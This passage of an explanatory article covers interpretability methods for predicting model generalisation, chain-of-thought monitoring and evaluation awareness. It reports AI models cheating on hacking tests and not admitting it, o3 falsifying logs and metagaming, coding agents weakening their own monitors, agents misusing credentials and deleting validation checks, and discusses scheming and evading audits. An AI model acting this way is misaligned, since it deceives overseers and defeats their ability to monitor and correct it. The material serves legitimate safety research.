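# Using interpretability to predict and control how AI models generalise

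## Background: generalisation and what can be read inside a model

Generalisation is how a machine-learning model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Researchers who use interpretability to study generalisation want to predict how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried, and to control which behaviour it learns. Both goals are hard for the same reason. Developers choose a neural network's data and training procedure, but they do not specify what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

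### Generalisation and shortcuts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers commonly check the result by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test inputs are new to the model but in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training inputs. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution.

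*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The classifier had learned to tell which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on that hospital's scans. Because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, it could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned little about pneumonia itself. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which works on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution ones.

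They also demonstrated the problem with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters changed the layout, because it had learned position rather than shape. Classifying by position or by shape gives the same answer on every picture with the original layout, a condition researchers call underspecification.

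Moving the stars exposed this shortcut, but somebody first had to suspect that position mattered. Such black-box tests use only inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the weights and the numbers that the network computes along the way, which requires access that companies often do not give to outsiders.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models in use today are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples, with the caveat that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

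A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes two updates and adds them on:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is just the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer takes its input from this sum. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

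The attention update comes from several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The head scores how well the current token matches each token up to and including itself, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own learned matrices, sums them using the weights, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the other half of the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for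 the next token.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. "An activation" often means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, so reading one requires choosing a layer and a position.

A single entry of that vector seldom means anything. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space of the residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Individual neurons inside the MLP are somewhat more likely to have a clear meaning, but many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector in activation space that activations lie further along when a particular concept or trait is present. The idea that models represent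 concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

### Directions, probes and edits

Suppose each of a model's activations has only three numbers, and a researcher wants to find positive and negative sentiment in film reviews. She runs two positive and two negative reviews through the model and records the activation at the last token of each.

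| Review | Activation | Score along the direction | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, first | (6, 0, 4) | 7.2 | 0.99 |
| Positive, second | (4, 2, 4) | 5.6 | 0.92 |
| Negative, first | (1, 0, 2) | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Negative, second | (1, 2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| New review | (7, 2, −1) | 5.0 | 0.62 |

The simplest way to get a direction is a difference of means. The positive activations average (5, 1, 4) and the negative ones (1, 1, 1). Subtracting gives (4, 0, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives r = (0.8, 0, 0.6). An activation x's score along this direction is the dot product x·r, the sum of the products of matching entries. The new review scores 7 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 0.6 = 5, close to the positive examples.

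A linear probe gets there by training. It is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input: it multiplies each entry by a weight, adds an offset and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the model alone. If it stopped at weights (1, 0, 1) and an offset of −5.5, the probe would give the outputs in the last column. It agrees with the difference of means on the four labelled reviews and is a good deal less sure about the new one. (The blog Astral Codex Ten uses "linear probe" for the averaging method too, so the name alone does not always settle which one a writer has in mind.)

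In real models, a probe and the difference of means can find nearly the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using the adjectives in template sentences about films. The directions from the two methods had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. A random direction had a similarity of about 0.005 with either. The sentiment score also depended on the layer. In a phrase such as "You never fail", "fail" scores as negative in the first couple of layers and as positive a few layers later, once the network has processed the negation.

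Both remaining operations edit the activation while the model is running, and the later layers use the edited version. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving x + αr. With α = −10, the new review's activation becomes (−1, 2, −7) and its score drops from 5 to −5. Ablation along a direction subtracts the activation's component along r, giving x − (x·r)r. This leaves (3, 2, −4), with a score of 0. The middle entry stays at 2 in both cases because r's middle entry is 0. More broadly, ablation means removing or neutralising any internal component to see what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes replacing a component's activation with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on a different input.

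Tigges and colleagues tried steering on the opening of a very positive film review. As they subtracted larger multiples of the sentiment direction, the continuations became more negative and stayed reasonably coherent. They were still wary of the technique, because a large enough edit produces activations unlike any in normal use, which are out-of-distribution for the layers that receive them.

All of this requires a person to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Cirillo and colleagues' formulation, the training objective penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features used. Researchers dispute how faithfully these features describe the model's own computation.

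AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well the scores from a probe or other detector separate two groups. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives three dishonest answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The dishonest answer scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a dishonest and an honest answer, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

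AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they would be in use, where a threshold has to be set. With the threshold at 0.5, this detector catches two out of three lies and wrongly flags one in four honest answers. If it kept those rates on 1,000 answers that included three lies, it would catch two of the lies and raise about 250 false alarms.

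### Seeing a pattern and changing it

A successful probe is observational evidence that a pattern in the activations goes along with some property. Causal evidence shows that changing the pattern changes the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a tiny network in which a probe succeeds on a value that doesn't affect the output. The network takes three whole numbers i, j and k, and its middle layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k. Only the second of these values feeds the output. For the input 1, 2, 3, the middle layer holds (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. A probe reads i + j from the first value without error, but overwriting that value with 100 leaves the output at 6. The probe result alone could therefore lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

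Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method. A probe may also pick up accidental correlations, because activations can have thousands of entries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

How much the gap matters depends on the goal. A pattern that plays no part in the model's computation can still help predict a behaviour, provided it still occurs with that behaviour when the inputs change. This condition is hard to meet, since a probe can learn a shortcut as easily as any other classifier. Control requires causal evidence, because editing a pattern that the model does not use will not change its behaviour.

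Tigges and colleagues tested whether the sentiment direction has a causal role by ablating it while a model classified film reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. In a two-way task, where guessing gets 50%, a loss of that size would be a fall from 100% to 62%. Nearly half of the effect came from ablating the direction at the commas alone. The model had evidently stored the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation after it, so a researcher who studied only the emotional words would have missed it.

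Their results also suggest that the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing it. The probe's direction sorted positive from negative words in GPT-2 small with 89% accuracy, the highest of five methods. Tigges and colleagues then took pairs of real reviews with opposite sentiment and, in a second model, replaced one review's value along the direction with the other's. This flipped the model's verdict in 16.8% of cases with the probe's direction. It flipped 53.5% with a direction found by distributed alignment search, which chooses a direction for its effect on the output, though that direction had been slightly worse at sorting words. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because the sorting and swapping tests used different models and distributed alignment search had the advantage of training on something close to the swapping test.

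Causal tests also need controls, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network may damage its output. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), ablating a direction for positive versus negative emotion reduced the language model Qwen3-8B's accuracy on sentiment by 37.2 percentage points. Ablating random directions of equal size reduced accuracy by at most 0.88 points on any of three models, which rules out general damage as the explanation. The test doesn't show how the model computes sentiment, so the paper limits its claim to the direction.

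Stronger evidence is needed to show a causal mechanism, which is a set of internal variables such that changing them changes the output in the way a stated algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues test for one by swapping values between runs. For example, a network might add x and y, hold the sum at a certain location, and then add z. To test this hypothesis, they would run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the value at that location, and paste it into a run on (1, 2, 3). The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 12, and the corresponding predictions hold for all other pairs of inputs, that location holds the sum and the network uses it. The tiny network described above fails on this first pair because it still outputs 6.

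Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Both got more than 99% of their training examples right. On a deliberately hard test set, the network built on the language model BERT scored 88.5%, while the other, which used an older recurrent design, scored 46.3%. Using the swaps, the researchers found that the BERT network contained part of the step-by-step logic behind the correct answers, but they found no such structure in the other. The difference in generalisation therefore matched an internal difference, but ordinary testing had already revealed the gap, and explaining a known gap is easier than predicting one.

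## What outputs and written reasoning leave undetermined

A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, as with the pictures of stars and moons. Developers face the same problem with a language model that has passed every test so far. They know what it did on those inputs, but several different rules could have produced that behaviour.

### Rules that agree until the inputs change

If two rules, f and g, give the same output on every training example, they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the training data cannot distinguish them. An in-distribution test may not help much either. If f and g disagree on a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution, the chance that they agree on all of n randomly chosen test inputs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 test inputs, that chance is about 90%. Out of distribution, the fraction can be far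 larger. For example, if the stars and moons swapped corners, a rule based on position and a rule based on shape would disagree on every picture.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated the problem across several kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same model design on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The resulting models scored almost identically on ordinary held-out tests, but their scores varied much more on out-of-distribution inputs, such as eye scans from a type of camera not in the training set. The models had learned different rules, and if a developer had trained only one, the random seed would have determined which rule it learned.

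The rule can also concern what a model aims for. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it pursued a goal that had only coincided with the intended one during training, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

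Training favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is a research agenda on which of these rules language models tend to learn by default. This matters most when developers cannot easily penalise a bad rule by looking at the model's behaviour. The agenda's examples are reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its developers did not intend, and scheming, in which it hides the goals it is pursuing. A scheming model that behaves perfectly throughout training has the same loss as an honest one.

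Inspecting the training data does not remove the ambiguity. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes misalignment that leaves signs in the later stages of training data from misalignment that does not. The detectable kind includes emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow form of bad behaviour leads to others. The undetectable kind includes cases where each example looks harmless alone but the collection teaches something unwanted. For instance, a model may refuse too many requests because its training examples of refusing and complying were badly balanced. Anthropic also raises the theoretical possibility that rewarding long-range planning could lead to power-seeking in deployment, even if the planning in training always served benign ends. It expects such accidental patterns to be less severe than a coherent hidden goal, at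 least at current capability levels.

If two models compute the same function by different methods, someone who only wants to predict their outputs does not need to tell them apart. Internal differences matter for prediction when they eventually lead to different behaviour, as they did in the two sentence-comparison networks that Geiger and colleagues studied. Finding such a difference from outputs alone requires some idea of the rules the models follow.

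### What the chain of thought leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text could reveal what a model is basing its answer on. If a model that screens job applications writes that it is ranking candidates by postcode, people can discover this without designing a special test.

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the answer. It is monitorable for a behaviour, such as cheating, if a reader can use it to tell whether the behaviour is taking place. A chain of thought that omits many of these considerations might still be monitorable if the task is so long that the model has to write down its steps.

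*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how faithful models' chains of thought are. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

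The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar omissions in 2026, in tasks much closer to real work. It tested the hacking skills of five leading models and counted any step as cheating if it broke a stated rule or went outside the bounds of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. These are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. The models often did not reason about cheating in their chain of thought, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), and some wrote hardly any reasoning for the flagged step. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

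AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, and there is independent evidence that models have struggled to disguise their reasoning on purpose. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study in which OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to solve problems while following instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Over more than 13,000 tasks, the models managed this between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment in models up to GPT-5.2, but less so about omission, since a model does not need fine control over its reasoning to leave something out.

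Newer models also seem to be harder to monitor. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring a pak to před programátorem*, OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card (the release's safety document) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The blogger concludes that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, but concedes that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

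Part of the difficulty comes from training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. Metagaming increased over the run in tests of both capability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It also increased in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

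The words changed too, with terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" coming to stand for whatever was grading or overseeing the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this, so an automated search for words like "test" would have missed it.

In one scenario, an agent has recorded values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Late in capability training, 54.9% of o3's attempts contained metagaming and 95.2% ended in misaligned action. The figures were 2.7% and 0.7% in the released model, which had since gone through alignment training. o3 may have learned to act well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming. Both explanations fit the outputs and the written reasoning, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which was correct.

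### Good behaviour that depends on the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a problem for testing because a model may act on it, in which case its test results describe a condition that will not hold in use. Consider an agent that meets a warning in the middle of a task. Here are three rules it could have learned:

| Learned rule | Recognised test, purpose guessed correctly | Recognised test, purpose guessed wrongly | Real use, no sign of checking |
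|---|---|---|---|
| Respect warnings | Respects it | Respects it | Respects it |
| Respect warnings when someone is checking | Respects it | Respects it | May ignore it |
| Do what the test seems to reward | Respects it | May ignore it | Unclear |

An evaluation whose purpose is obvious produces only the first column of results, where all three rules agree.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming, then tested them in 26 set-ups that went well beyond the training scenarios. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The training also made the models more explicit about suspecting a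 test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these suspicions from the chain of thought and decreased when they added them, so the lower rates may partly reflect the models' suspicion of a test rather than excellent generalisation.

The edits provide causal evidence from text alone. They suggest that some of the improvement may disappear in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But the method works only on suspicions that a model writes down. Researchers can also look for test recognition in activations and suppress it there. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sees no clear way to fix the problem without risking making the awareness less visible instead of less common.

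Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six models on an evaluation called "Respect warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Statements that the model was being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

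The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When models correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they instead inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task, which would make ignoring the warning the right answer, they succeeded in only 22.8%. This pattern is hard to explain by a simple policy of behaving well when watched, and it looks more like the last row of the table. The evidence is modest, since the study covered six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately. The study also sorted attempts by what the models wrote, so the numbers do not establish that the models' guesses caused the results.

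Metagaming can also change with a scenario's incentives, so a developer could not measure it once and subtract it. In another of the o3 scenarios, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above a threshold on a set of questions, which gives it a reason to underperform. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a version in which a score below the threshold blocked deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated rose during training only in the version that rewarded underperformance.

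For these reasons, a developer can conclude less from a model passing an alignment test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden, harmful goal, and that a model without one passes the test 95% of the time. If a model with the harmful goal would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model has the goal from 10% to about 2%. If it can recognise the test and conceal the goal, so that it passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9.5%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument about current alignment assessments. It proposes measuring how well models can notice and evade an audit, and using the results to decide how much weight to give an audit that finds no problems.

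### How far testing from the outside can go

Developers can reply that they need to know how often a model will misbehave, not which rule it has learned, and that they can estimate this rate from its behaviour if their samples are good enough. The case for this black-box approach has become considerably stronger in 2026.

In December, OpenAI published an account of how it measures alignment. The company runs fixed evaluations for known problems, monitors models during training and real work, and gives other AI agents a large computing budget to search for failures. These auditor agents can change a task, watch the response and adapt their next attempt, so they can reach inputs that neither a fixed test nor ordinary traffic contains. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling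 the user.

OpenAI also reports that models that scored better on the "Respect warnings" evaluation tended to do better in production, even though the evaluation gave the wrong rates. A developer can therefore still use it to help judge which of two versions respects warnings more. But one standard correction can't convert a score into a production rate, because the gap between test and production varied by 27 points across the six models.

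Developers can improve their evaluations as they discover failures. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the failures. OpenAI reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This useful generalisation from test to deployment didn't require anyone to identify the model's internal rule, but it did require letting the failures happen first, under supervision.

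Anthropic also argues from experience that its earlier models could not have hidden a coherent harmful goal across a huge volume of use, so any such goal would have produced warning signs. It saw none, and takes this as evidence that its development process tends not to produce such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from the previous model was unusually large. The argument relies on models being unable to hide such a goal, so it will keep getting weaker as models improve.

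The most quantitative work of this kind, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), predicts misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent, de-identified conversations between users and an existing OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model then counts each known kind, and the frequency of each kind is the forecast. After release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

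OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests forecasts of how often models misbehave, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehaviour and were fixed before the researchers looked at the production figures, although they benefited from a change to the method made after that model's release. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

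The method was especially good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual evaluation, a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused trouble, was right in 7 of the 13, close to chance.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that forecasts from their replays would beat a naive guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The data did not support this hypothesis under their chosen scoring rule (p = 0.66). Many of GPT-5.4's rates had hardly changed, which made the naive guess hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays had the smaller error in 8. Developers will care most about those categories, but they cannot know beforehand which ones they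 are.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model, so any remaining discrepancy had to come from the simulation. They concluded that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. This looks like an engineering problem that can perhaps be solved. The method also had its best success with calculator hacking, which the automated audit would have found before release when the behaviour first appeared, in GPT-5.1.

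Replay also makes the test much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of the real traffic and 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replays, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of alignment tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have little opportunity to do so in replays.

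Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. They had another language model imitate the tools' responses instead. At first, a model trying to tell the real record from the simulated one was wrong only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original code, the earlier tool responses and similar records. In its more cautious December account, OpenAI says that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, and that each generation of models is better at noticing them.

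Outsiders can use a version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader did not greatly reduce accuracy on the misaligned behaviours they tested. The error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could have been chance.

For fairly common misbehaviour in familiar kinds of conversation, replay removes much of the need to know the underlying rule, because the sample shows the consequences of whatever rule the model follows. But OpenAI does not expect replay to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Auditor agents may find such a failure by searching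 for it, but they deliberately make it more likely, so their results don't show how often it would occur in use.

It is even harder to predict how a model will behave on inputs that do not exist yet. Past conversations cannot include a tool that the company introduces later, or the uses that people will invent for a more capable model. A larger sample of them would not help, because two rules for the model's behaviour may agree on every past conversation and disagree once the new tool is introduced. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. Some of the grading also depends on reasoning that future models may not write down.

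We can know everything a model did without knowing why. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during ordinary engineering work, two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the agents' actions and written reasoning but could not tell whether they had failed to understand why monitoring matters or had a specific tendency to evade it. A clearer instruction might fix a misunderstanding, but a tendency to evade monitoring could reappear in another form. OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents many times from the same point, and probe their internal activations.

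## Predicting a model's rule from patterns in its activations

Two models that follow different rules may process familiar inputs differently even when they give the same answers. If so, a developer could use a model's activations on familiar inputs to predict which rule it will follow on new ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on hundreds of small transformers whose training data fitted two different rules.

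### A counting rule and a nesting rule

The models read a string of parentheses and answered true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols, c(j) the number of closing ones, and n the length of the string. The rules are:

- Counting: true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Nesting is the usual rule for balanced brackets, in which nothing can close before it has opened. The rules disagree about the string `())(`:

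| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts the string because it has two opening and two closing parentheses. The nesting rule rejects it at the third symbol, where the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones.

Half of the training strings, such as `(())`, satisfied both rules, and the other half, such as `()))`, satisfied neither, so a model could classify all of them correctly with either rule. For the out-of-distribution test, Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an order that breaks the nesting rule. A model that counts accepts all of these strings and a model that checks nesting rejects all of them, so the share a model rejects can serve as its nesting score.

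The researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random seed, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Every model got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but their results on the new strings formed clusters. Sixty-six models accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90%, though only three rejected all of them. Many of the three-layer models fell in between. Changing only the random seed sometimes moved the nesting score by more than 90 percentage points.

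On new strings, eighteen models followed a rule the researchers had not planned for, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. This gave them a nesting score of about 55%. The rule would fail on half of the familiar strings that break both rules, so these models must have been doing something else in-distribution. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

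### Finding the nesting rule in attention

The models gave their answer at a special token that marks the end of the string, so the researchers recorded how strongly each head attended from this token to each parenthesis. They were looking for heads whose attention separated violations from other symbols. A violation is a position where the string up to and including that symbol has more closing parentheses than opening ones, like the third symbol of `())(`.

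A head tracks violations on a string if a single threshold on its attention weights separates all the violations from all the other symbols. In `()))`, for example, the violations are the third and fourth symbols. A head that gives the four symbols weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40 tracks violations, since a threshold of 0.2 separates them from the rest. If the weights were 0.05, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, no threshold would work, so the head would not be tracking violations. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

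Nearly all the models with hierarchical heads had at least one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the last symbol is a violation, and to the other symbols if it is not. The types behave alike on some strings and differently on others:

| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
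|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (familiar) | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| `)(((` (familiar) | 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| `())(` (new) | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

Among models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

Counting alone does not obviously require a model to track where the violations are, so a hierarchical head suggests that a model has learned nesting. The researchers tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, because no one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Of the models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer can check nesting with nearly uniform attention, which would not produce a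 hierarchical head.

They then made predictions about models that had played no part in fitting the predictor. They compared the hierarchical-head rule with a classifier that used general statistics about attention, such as how much of it falls on the last tenth of the string. They also tried a predictor that knew only a model's depth, width and weight decay. The table gives the AUROC for picking out models in the nesting cluster:

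| Information used | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted a model's rule best when the predictor had already seen other models with the same settings. A developer in that position would gain little by looking at attention. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were barely better than chance, while the attention patterns were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.73. A developer who has just trained a new kind of model is closer to this second situation. The attention patterns would give them useful evidence, but not enough to settle which rule the model follows.

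Attention also helped predict nesting scores among models with the same depth and weight decay. In every combination of these settings that produced both high and low scores, at least three quarters of the models with a hierarchical head scored at or above the median for models without one.

### A second test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. A model could follow a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, or a hierarchical rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary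 rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"
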